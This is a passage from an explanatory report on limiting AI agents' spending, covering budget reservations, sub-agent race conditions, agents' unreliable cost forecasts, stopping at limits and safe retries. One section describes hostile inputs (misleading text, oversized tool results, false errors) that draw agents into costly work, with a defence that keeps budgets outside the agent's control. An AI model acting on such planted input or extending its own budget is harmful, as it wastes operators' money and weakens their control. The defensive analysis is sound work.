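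AWS announced a similar product, Bedrock Gateway, on December 1, 2026. Administrators can set dollar limits for users and groups, such as a higher limit for research staff than for accountants (Kelly, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, 2026). The product also estimates the cost of each agent and session for customers of AWS's agent platform (EconoTimes, *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls*, 2026), but so far only customers admitted to a preview can use it. In its press release, AWS promises that the gateway enforces budgets before a request reaches the model (PR Newswire, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, 2026).

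Checking the total before each request does not prevent every overrun. The network company Cloudflare offers a gateway that also checks before it forwards a request. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the gateway records each request's cost only when the request is complete, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

### Five sub-agents and one remaining dollar

Suppose a run has spent $9 of its $10 budget. Five sub-agents check the budget at the same moment, and each sees that $1 is left. Each then makes a call that costs $0.80, which is within the remaining dollar, but the five calls together cost $4 and bring the total to $13.

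Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on whether one sub-agent records its cost before the next one checks the total. If n calls pass the check before any of them records its cost, and each costs at most m, the overshoot can approach n × m. In this example, a single agent that makes one call at a time can overshoot by up to $0.80, while a hundred sub-agents can overshoot by up to $80, eight times the budget.

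Faster billing cannot remove this problem, because the exact cost of a call is not determined until the model finishes answering. If that takes ten seconds, any number of other calls can start in the meantime.

The usual remedy is to reserve the most each call could cost and correct the amount afterwards, as Chen and colleagues' gateway does. Let B be the budget, S the spending so far and R the total of the current reservations. A call that could cost at most m may start only if

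S + R + m ≤ B.

If each of the five calls could cost up to $1, the account develops like this:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-agents start | $9.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| One sub-agent reserves $1 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| The other four ask for $1 each and get nothing | $9.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| The call finishes and costs $0.80 | $9.80 | $0.00 | $0.20 |

The run ends at $9.80. The remaining $0.20 can't cover another call that could cost up to $1, so the other four sub-agents have to stop or use a cheaper action.

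Spending never exceeds B, however many sub-agents there are, provided that no call costs more than its reservation. When a call settles, the account replaces the reservation with the actual charge, which cannot raise the total.

### Checking and reserving in one step

The race would return if a sub-agent could check the budget and then reserve the money in a separate step, because another sub-agent might reserve it in between. A program can prevent this with a lock that only one sub-agent can hold at a time. If the sub-agents run on different machines, they can keep the account in a shared database and reserve with a single command:

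```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 1.00
WHERE run_id = 42
  AND spent + reserved + 1.00 <= total;
```

The call may start if the command changes a row; otherwise, there was not enough money left. When several sub-agents send this command at once, PostgreSQL updates the row for one command at a time and rechecks the condition before each update, so two sub-agents can't reserve the same dollar.

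The lock should last only as long as the update, which normally takes a few milliseconds. Holding it until the model answers would also prevent the race, but then the sub-agents could make only one call at a time.

Reservations need a maximum cost for every action. For a model call, the maximum comes from the input length, the output limit and the price of each, not from the agent's own forecast. For a BigQuery query under on-demand pricing, the "maximum bytes billed" setting described earlier provides one. A rented machine has no maximum cost unless something switches it off. If it costs $0.50 an hour and the operator's software deletes it after four hours, the agent can reserve $2, plus an allowance for traffic and storage.

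### Parents, children and unknown outcomes

Zhang's Agent libOS, which counts a child process's use towards its parent's total, also makes reservations before it sends an action to an outside service. As with the hierarchical quotas described earlier, each reservation has to fit at every level. A sub-agent with $0.50 left can't reserve $0.40 if its run has only $0.30 left. The system also has to reserve the money at both levels together or not at all. Otherwise, money could stay reserved at one level for a call that never starts.

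Agent libOS allows an action only if the process has the necessary permissions and the action fits the budget. Neither unspent budget nor a person's approval can make up for a missing permission.

Settling a charge is harder when the program doesn't know whether its request succeeded. Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider for a machine that will cost $5, and the program crashes before the reply arrives. The provider may have started the machine or may never have received the request. If the program restarts, releases the reservation and sends the request again, the agent may pay for two machines while its budget shows only one.

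Agent libOS handles such cases in three steps, which Zhang calls prepare, dispatch and settle. It saves a record of what it is about to do, sends the request, and records the outcome. If it restarts and finds a request it sent but never settled, it leaves the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request. If the provider lets it look up a receipt, Agent libOS can use that to find out what happened. Otherwise, it can mark the task as needing attention.

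For the budget, the safe choice is to keep the $5 reserved until someone knows the answer. This may leave money unused, but it can't cause overspending. Khan's software counts the whole reservation for a failed call as spent, which is simpler but can be wasteful. An agent with a $10 budget that reserves $1 for each attempt could use up its budget on ten failed calls, even if the provider charged nothing for them, though this would at least end a retry loop.

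### Khan's experiments

Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overspending incidents, built a budget for agents written in the programming language Rust and compared it with five existing controls. The main test reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a limit of only two cents. Three of the existing controls, from the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, cap the number of steps or turns. The other two track cost: a function modelled on the tool AgentGuard, and the budgets in LiteLLM, a gateway for model requests. All five exceeded the two-cent limit in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's budget never did.

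Khan repeated the test with three cheaper models from different providers and a budget of $0.0054. The step limits let spending exceed the budget by up to 1,395%, or about 7.5 cents. The overshoot was worst with models that write long answers. The two cost trackers did better because they detected the overspending after one call and blocked the next.

These percentages depend on the tiny budgets. If a cost tracker allows one extra two-cent call, it doubles the cost of a two-cent run but adds only 0.2% to a $10 run. For a single agent that makes cheap calls one at a time, checking after each call may be good enough. A larger budget does not make a step limit more accurate, however.

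The smaller budget, $0.0054, also makes Khan's software look better in one comparison than it should. The software kept Claude Haiku 4.5 within that budget by refusing every call, because the budget was too small for a single reservation. The two-cent test is more informative because it left the agent room to do some work.

Thirty identical results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Khan ran many of the tests at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same every time. In a further 160 runs, at four temperatures from 0 to 1, there was no overspending, and the budget never refused a call that would have fitted within it.

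With only one agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust software when both used the same cost estimates. The estimates matter more than the programming language. A Python imitation with a coarser estimate overspent on two of the three providers because it reserved too little.

The choice of software mattered more once several sub-agents shared a budget. Khan reproduced the race in Python using asyncio, a library that lets a program work on other tasks while one is waiting. Without proper coordination, the sub-agents overshot the budget in all 30 runs. Three correct versions, including a Python counter with a lock, did not overshoot in any run. The lock is easy to omit because an asyncio program normally runs only one piece of code at a time, so it may look safe without one. But after a sub-agent checks the budget, it waits for the model, and the others can check the budget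 during that wait.

Khan's Rust budget prevents the mistake before the program runs. Rust can treat a value as something that the program may use only once, like a banknote. When an agent divides its budget, it gives up the original and gets two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. In simplified form, with amounts in units of a thousandth of a cent, dividing $10 looks like this:

```rust
let (a, b) = budget.split(400_000, 600_000)?;
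start_sub_agent(a);       // has $4
start_sub_agent(b);       // has $6
start_sub_agent(budget);  // error: the program has already used this
```

The compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects the last line. It also rejects code that copies a budget. If a programmer accidentally discards a budget, the money in it goes unspent, but this can't cause overspending. Sub-agents can also return unused money for the parent to merge back into its own budget, which wastes less than a fixed division.

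Khan compared this with Agent Contracts, another research system, which enforces its limits while the program is running. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a budget of two cents, neither system overspent, nor did a Python counter with a lock. A team that already has a correct lock would therefore not limit its spending any better by switching to Khan's software, but it would gain protection against a later change that breaks the lock.

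Most of the projects in Khan's catalogue can't use that protection because they are written in Python, whose compiler can't make this check. The Rust budget also works only inside one program. For agents that run on many machines, Khan recommends a shared quota service, where a database command like the one above would enforce the limit.

### The price of reserving the maximum

A safe reservation is usually much larger than the real charge, mainly because nobody knows how long a model's answer will be. Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An agent sends it 10,000 tokens and allows an answer of up to 8,000. The reservation is

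10,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 + 8,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.15.

If the answer has only 500 tokens, the call costs $0.0375, a quarter of the reservation. Lowering the output limit to 2,000 tokens would reduce the reservation to $0.06 but cut off any longer answer.

Khan's default method also overestimates the input because it counts the bytes in the request, and a token usually covers several bytes. For Anthropic's models, it doubles the estimate as a safety margin, because requests with complicated tool descriptions used up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the unadjusted estimate. Khan puts the default reservations at four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls had very large reservations.

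This matters more when the budget is small or many sub-agents start at once. In the example above, an agent with $10 that makes one call at a time can continue until less than $0.15 is left, so it leaves at most 1.5% of its budget unspent. But if the agent starts 100 sub-agents at once, their reservations total $15 and only 66 can begin, even though all 100 calls would cost $3.75. The other 34 can start a few seconds later, once some of the first calls have settled, if the program lets them wait instead of treating the refusal as final.

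Large reservations cost more on prepaid accounts. Khan gives the example of 1,000 sessions a day that cost $0.50 each on average. The agents spend $500, but the default reservations tie up $3,000.

Khan tested two ways to reduce this. Adjusting estimates based on earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without slowing the calls. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brought the ratio close to 1, but added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or about 47 to 87 seconds over a run of 50 calls. Exact counting may suit an agent that works for hours, but the delay would annoy someone waiting for a result.

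### Hidden reasoning tokens

Reserving the maximum fails if a call can cost more than its supposed maximum, which Khan warns can happen with reasoning models. Providers charge for the hidden text these models generate before they answer, and Khan says the limit on output tokens does not always cover it. In the earlier example, the agent reserved $0.12 for an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. If the model also generates 30,000 hidden tokens at the same price, they add $0.45, and the call costs at least three times its total reservation.

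A milder form of the race is then still possible. Five sub-agents can each reserve an amount that fits the budget and still overspend together, because every call can cost more than was reserved for it. An operator can add an allowance for reasoning to each reservation, but Khan found that first guesses at this allowance were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

Khan therefore recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control for these models, with the agent's budget as a backup. Some providers let a program set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, which it can include in the reservation. Others offer only effort levels, such as low or high, which do not set a maximum cost. For those models, an operator can limit how many calls run at once, so that fewer can exceed their reservations before the actual charges are recorded.

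## Can an agent be relied on to watch its own budget?

An agent's forecasts of its own costs can save money, but they can't replace a limit, because in tests agents have mostly underestimated their costs and recognised failure late. Reservations can keep a run within its budget, but they aren't a way to judge whether the rest of the money is worth spending. The agent seems better placed to judge that, because its record contains the task and everything it has tried so far. If it could forecast its costs accurately, it could abandon hopeless tasks early and ask for more money before it ran out.

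### Forecasts before a run

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs reported on GitHub. Each model could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but instead of fixing the bug, it had to estimate how many tokens it would need to do so. The researchers compared these estimates with the number of tokens the model used when it attempted the same task.

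The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in use (0.39 squared). All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because token use varies even on the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every task. The largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a developer were also a weak guide to token use. Of the tasks they expected to take more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

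Forecasting also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's forecasts used less than 6% as many tokens as the tasks themselves, but those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many as the tasks.

The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens per task. An agent that could tell during a run that it was failing could therefore save many tokens.

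### Forecasts during a run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can do this. They used five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments:

| Environment | Task | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
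| SWE-bench | Fix reported software faults | Tokens, with at most 160 rounds |
| Warehouse | Manage a simulated distributor's stock and cash | Money, time and storage space |

The researchers first had the models do the tasks with no budget in force, and recorded every step and the resources it used. They then replayed each recording, and at every round except the last, they gave the same model the record so far and a summary of the resources used. The model had to answer with either a range for the resources the rest of the run would use or "impossible", meaning the run would fail or exceed the budget. Since the run was already over, the researchers knew the right answer, and the tokens spent on forecasting could not change it.

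To score the warnings, Lin and colleagues used F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of doomed cases that get a warning):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 forecasts come from runs that fail, and the model predicts "impossible" for 20 of them and for five forecasts from runs that succeed. Its precision is 20/25 = 0.8, its recall is 20/40 = 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62. To score the model's overall judgement of whether a task could be finished, the researchers averaged this F1 with the F1 for "feasible".

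They scored the ranges only on runs that succeeded. If the true remaining cost is R and the model predicts a range from L to H, the score is

1 − (H − L) / R

if the range contains R, and zero if it does not. The score can't fall below zero. With 1,000 tokens to go, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8 and a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2. A range of 1,010 to 1,100 scores nothing, although it only just misses.

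For every model in every environment, ranges that missed the actual value were more often too low than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones.

Skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at forecasting its resource use. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8%), but only 23.1% of its forecast ranges contained the true figure, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet, which answered 71.1% correctly. On Sokoban, Gemini was the best judge of whether a puzzle could be finished, yet only 8.8% of its ranges contained the true figure. The overall correlation was about 0.35, although the paper attaches this number to the ranges in one place and to the feasibility judgements in another. Either way, an operator can't assume that the best model for a task is also the best at forecasting its resource use.

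Projecting from a run's average spending so far often matched the models' forecasts for money. If a Warehouse run has spent $40,000 in 4 of its 12 turns, this method gives a forecast of another $80,000 for the remaining 8. The models did better at forecasting storage space, particularly early in a run.

Their most wasteful weakness was recognising failure late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. This share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Seeing more of a run did not always improve their forecasts. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban rose from 40.0% for first-round forecasts to 61.9% for forecasts from all rounds, but Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%.

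### Stopping a run on the agent's own warning

Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model answered "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, as a share of forecasts on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
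| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If an operator starts 1,000 runs at $2 each and 400 of them fail, stopping runs on the agent's warning would save about $220 to $510 but lose 16 to 42 successful runs. That is worthwhile if a success is worth a few dollars, but not if it is worth $100. The saving would be smaller in practice, because these figures leave out the tokens needed to ask for a forecast at every round.

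The benefit varied a lot between environments. On Search-R1, four of the five models saved almost nothing because most runs ended after a few rounds. On SWE-bench, savings ranged from 7% to 51%, with no false alarms.

The main problem is that 42% to 63% of failed runs, depending on the model, never triggered a warning, so only a limit outside the agent could have cut them short.

Training improved the warnings much more than the ranges. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples with correct answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. On Sokoban, the examples alone raised its accuracy in judging whether a puzzle could be finished from 25.5% to about 90%. When the researchers used only reinforcement learning, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

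The share of ranges containing the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%, and the middle of a typical range was still 28% off. Training on very wide ranges raised this share above 90%, but the middle of a typical range was about 170% off, too far to be much help in planning a budget.

The 47% that the paper's summary gives as the ceiling after training applies only to Sokoban. The same method reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for money in Warehouse, but 0% on SWE-bench. Models kept only 17–36% of their score in a different environment, so a team would probably have to train a forecaster on its own tasks.

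### A forecaster outside the agent

A separate program can make the forecast instead of the agent. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical program that learns from records of earlier runs and updates its forecast after every model call. The program makes no model calls of its own and needs about 33 milliseconds of computing time per run.

TokenCast predicts how many tokens each part of a run will add to the record and counts them again for each later call that resends them. If it predicts that the next three calls will add 6,000 tokens and that five more calls will follow, it adds 5 × 6,000 = 30,000 input tokens to its forecast.

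Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with agents' own forecasts on repeated runs of the same tasks. Both had to give ranges that would contain the true cost 90% of the time. Before a run, TokenCast's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time and the agents' ranges 52.7%. After each completed call, the figures were 91.2% and 77.0%.

TokenCast's ranges were more reliable partly because they were wider. Before a run, they spanned about 750,000 tokens on average, compared with 350,000 for the agents' ranges. An operator can't set a tight budget from a range that wide, but it reflects the uncertainty in token use more realistically. TokenCast's single-number estimates were on average slightly less accurate than those of the best competing method before a run, but their error was 28% smaller during a run.

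The researchers also replayed 288 coding runs to compare a fixed budget with a stopping rule based on TokenCast's forecasts. Runs under the forecast-based rule used 21.3% fewer tokens, and just as many reached their recorded end. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved their tasks, so the saving in tokens per solved task is unknown.

TokenCast also needs records of similar work. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its errors were 31–47% larger than the errors in the agents' own forecasts. Once it had records from 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15–18% smaller than theirs. A team starting a new type of work may therefore have to rely on the agent's forecasts at first, with a generous cap as protection.

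### Showing an agent its remaining budget

An agent can't plan its spending if it doesn't have the figures. For Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, the remedy was a short note after each tool result, which tells a web-search agent how many calls it has used and how many are left. Across three models and three sets of questions, the note raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had these results on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions:

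| Calls allowed per tool | Budget shown? | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |

With the note showing its budget, the agent was about as accurate as one with ten times the budget and cost 31% less. But it cost 31% more than the agent with the same budget and no note. Showing the budget helped the agent use its calls better but did not make it spend less. The note also included an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, which encouraged spending.

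In this experiment, the surrounding program stopped the agent as soon as it had used up its calls for either tool, so the results can't show whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every round, but let them overspend. Before any extra training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

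The researchers then trained the models with ten different budget-based rewards. One of the simplest gives 1 point for solving the task within budget and 0 for anything else. Under that reward, an agent about to run out of budget with its task unfinished loses nothing by carrying on. A stricter version deducts a point whenever the agent overspends, even if it solves the task. The stricter reward generally produced the best compliance, but the agents solved fewer tasks within budget. Their success rate was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the simpler reward.

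With only ten rounds available, agents trained on some of these rewards also made more API calls per round, about 1.9 compared with about one for an agent trained only to solve tasks. Much of the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks not used in training. Still, none of the rewards Lamb and colleagues tried produced perfect compliance across all budgets. Even if an agent complied 99% of the time, about ten runs in every 1,000 would overspend, and its training would not cap the amount.

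Larger and newer models also run out of budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, had to find ways to process millions of items, such as product listings, using few resources. Each run had ten hours and a budget equivalent to five million tokens. The agents could check what was left at any time, and their instructions warned that the run would end when they reached either limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs ended at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file.

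In one of these cases, a summary of GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned "keeping an eye on the budget". The agent then started a script that labelled thousands of items through paid model calls, and the budget ran out soon after. An agent can check its budget only between actions, so one action that starts thousands of calls can use up the rest of it.

Sonthalia and colleagues also describe an agent that stopped much too early, a mistake that a budget limit can't detect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 rows of a file with millions, mistook them for the whole job and finished with almost 99% of its budget unused.

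### When the input is hostile

The failures described so far were accidents, but people can also cause overspending on purpose. An agent reads web pages, documents and tool results that others may control, and an attacker can use these to draw it into long, useless work without breaking into the system or changing the agent's permissions. The agent may still finish its task, so a correct answer does not rule out an attack. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks made individual requests up to 658 times as expensive.

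An agent's own forecasts are a weak defence against an attacker who can add to the record they depend on, because text that misleads the agent about its task may also mislead it about its progress.

The defence in *Bounded Autonomy* puts spending decisions in a separate program that the agent can't change. This program includes the gateway described earlier, which reserves tokens before each model call. Before a run starts, the program divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. The program checks the business's own records, such as the status of an order, to see whether a subtask is complete, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished.

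Each subtask gets a token budget once, and retrying or replanning does not renew it. The program bases the amount on a high estimate of what subtasks needed in normal runs:

B = 1.02 × max(Y, q)

where Y is that estimate and q is the most the first model call could use. If Y is 40,000 tokens and q is 18,000, the subtask gets 40,800. In the tests, the gateway also limited each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call to two minutes.

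An attacker could make a task fail by getting the agent to use up a strict budget. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of a run's total tokens as a recovery pool, or 50,000 tokens out of 500,000. When a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the program can rebuild the agent's record from facts it has checked and let the agent try again, using only tokens from the pool. A run gets at most three such attempts, and nothing refills the pool.

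The researchers tested the design with two models on 127 customer-service tasks, such as airline and retail requests. The comparison agent had the same subtasks, step limit and deadline, but no token budget, gateway or recovery. On normal tasks, the defence did little harm. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the protected agent and the comparison agent each completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed 86% and the comparison agent 83%, and they used nearly the same number of tokens.

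The researchers then added three kinds of hostile input at increasing strength. At the highest strength, the results for Qwen were:

| Hostile input | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with the defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text that stays in the record | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

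The defence worked best against oversized results, where it cut token use by 77%. It saved only 5% under false errors, which had added little to token use. Under lasting misleading text, it cut token use by 23%, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. The DeepSeek results were similar for token use, but at the highest strength the protected agent completed fewer tasks under all three kinds of input.

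Averaged over all strengths, Qwen completed 55–64% of attacked tasks with the recovery pool and 21–31% without it. It used less than 40% of the pool. A budget that simply ended the run would have protected the operator's money, but it would have let attackers make most tasks fail.

The comparison agent had no token budget, so these results do not show that an operator needs the whole design. An ordinary token cap on each run, together with a limit on the size of tool results, might have achieved much of the same saving. The design also depends on knowing the subtasks beforehand and being able to check each one, which is realistic for a refund or a flight change. An agent investigating why sales fell in one region has no list of subtasks to start from, although the limits on calls, time and total tokens would still work.

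### What to leave to the agent

An agent can reasonably decide how to use its budget, including which query to run first, whether to combine several calls, and when an answer is good enough. Showing it the remaining amount helps with these choices. If it chooses badly, the loss can't exceed the budget.

An agent can also be allowed to end a run early. It will sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded, and an operator can weigh that loss against the tokens saved on runs that would have failed. An agent may ask for a larger budget, but a person or a program outside its control should decide. Agents mostly underestimate what they still need and keep judging tasks feasible when they are bound to fail, so an agent that could extend its own budget would probably do so repeatedly on the runs that should stop.

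The total budget, the count of its usage and the power to stop the agent also belong outside the agent's control. So do limits on single actions and on the number of sub-agents, because a single action or a group of sub-agents can use up the budget before the agent next checks it. An operator can choose the total by looking at what similar runs have cost. If 95% of successful runs cost less than $6, a $6 cap would stop about one in 20 runs that would have succeeded, and 100 runs could cost at most $600. The agent's own forecast is a worse basis for the cap because it is usually too low and hostile text can distort it.

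## What should happen when a limit is reached?

Stopping an agent saves the resources it has not yet used but does not undo what it has already done. In *HiveMind* (2026), Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues describe starting 11 coding agents that shared one Anthropic account on April 15, 2026. Three agents stopped when their connections failed, after using about 45,000 tokens each. Agyemang and colleagues believe that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

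Lost work is often the mildest result of stopping an agent at a limit. The stop can leave a change half finished, and the provider may charge for an action whose result the agent never received. An email or a payment may be impossible to undo because it has already reached someone else's system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

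### Leaving things in order

Suppose an agent is raising the prices of 10,000 products in a shop's database and reaches its limit after 6,000. If every change was a separate command, the shop now has a mixture of old and new prices. If all the changes were in one transaction, the database restores the old prices, but the transaction would keep thousands of rows locked while it ran. A compromise is to change 100 products at a time and record the progress in the same transaction as each batch. A later run can continue from product 6,001.

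Rollback works only inside systems that support it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a design that can undo an agent's local changes and holds back outside effects, such as emails, until the whole group of actions has passed its checks. If a limit stops the agent before then, nobody receives an email about a change that was undone. After an email is sent, the system can only record it and perhaps send a correction.

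A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can continue. In the earlier example, each round added 1,000 tokens to the record and sent the whole record to the model. An agent that stops after 49 rounds and restarts from the beginning must resend 1,225,000 tokens to reach the same point. With a checkpoint at round 40, it resends 405,000. The checkpoint must also list the outside actions already taken, or the restarted agent may repeat them, for example by sending the same emails again.

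An agent also needs part of its budget to finish in an orderly way. At the model prices used earlier ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), a final call with a 50,000-token record and a 2,000-token answer costs $0.18. An operator with a $10 budget could therefore refuse ordinary calls that would take spending above $9.80 and keep the rest for a closing report. Agyemang and colleagues' system warns an agent at 85% of its token budget, then saves its state and stops it at 100%.

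When an agent stops at a limit, its closing report should state what is missing. If sub-agents have finished 17 of 20 sales regions, the figures for those regions may still be useful, but giving a total without disclosing that three regions are missing is worse than giving no total.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

An agent that resumes or gets a timeout often doesn't know whether its last action happened. Repeating a read-only query only adds load, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

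*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment, where some requests failed in ways that left the outcome unclear. When the action had happened and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of cases, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent it again.

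More careful checking can't solve this. If a request is lost, the agent has to resend it at some point to finish the task. If the request is only delayed and can arrive after that point, the agent will still resend it, because the two cases look the same to the agent. Waiting helps only when the longest possible delay is known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right outcome in 99% of cases, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave it in only 84%.

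The usual way to prevent duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. When Li added key support to every action that needed it, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of cases. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1".

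The program around the agent should therefore attach the keys and reuse them on retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that wording can mislead a model about which key to use. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled an extra, invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

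If a service doesn't accept keys, checking whether a call took effect before retrying it is still much better than retrying blindly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared the two on a task that involved sending one welcome message. At the highest rate of faults, checking reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20%.

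### How retries prolong an overload

Retries can also harm other users, even when each one is safe, by prolonging an overload after its original cause is gone. This is called a metastable failure, a term from Bronson and colleagues' *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

The slides for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describe a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, so requests begin to time out. Clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The server spends much of its time on requests that have already timed out, and their clients retry, so the overload continues.

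Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. One of the failures began at AWS on December 7, 2021, when a planned increase in capacity set off a hidden software fault and a surge of network traffic. Connections timed out, clients retried, and the retries caused more timeouts. The incident lasted 9.3 hours and affected DynamoDB, EC2 and several other services. Engineers ended it by moving load elsewhere and by load shedding, which means deliberately refusing some requests. Load shedding helped end more than half of the 22 failures.

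The study probably overstates how long a typical metastable failure lasts, since companies rarely publish reports on brief ones. But it shows that fixing the trigger may not be enough to end the failure.

The multiplying retries described earlier can make an overload much worse. Suppose the program running an agent, the tool server and the database library each try a request up to four times. If every attempt fails, the database receives

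4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests

for one query. The 80 queries in the shop example would become 5,120. If only one of the three programs retried, there would be at most 320.

It is easy to overlook one of these layers. According to *PAST-Bench* (2026), a comparison of personal agents, the agent program Hermes tries a model call up to three times, while a lower layer that receives the answer retries up to twice. If the two multiply, one call can become nine. An agent may also repeat more than the failed request. Cockroach Labs' *The Thundering Herd Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents may rerun everything since their last checkpoint. If the failed query was the twelfth since then, each retry sends 12 queries. (The company sells a database for such workloads.)

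### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

With exponential backoff, a client waits about twice as long before each new attempt. A random addition, called jitter, keeps clients that failed together from returning together. Agyemang and colleagues use

delay = min(d_max, d × 2ᵏ + a random amount between 0 and d)

where d is the basic delay, k the number of earlier retries and d_max the longest wait allowed. With d at one second, the first three waits are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5 seconds.

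That may be too little randomness for agents. In an earlier example, 50 agents sent 400 half-second queries at once to a database with 100 connections, and 300 of the queries failed. If all 300 are retried within one second, they need about 150 connections by Little's law, so many will fail again. If each agent instead picks a random delay between 0 and 8 seconds, the retries need about 19 connections.

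A retry budget limits the number of retries, whereas backoff only spreads them out. If the budget caps retries at 10% of normal requests, the 700 requests a second in Huang and colleagues' example can grow only to 770, so the server recovers once its capacity returns to 1,000. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar limit in AWS client software. Each retry takes permits from a token bucket that successful requests refill, so retries dwindle when most requests are failing.

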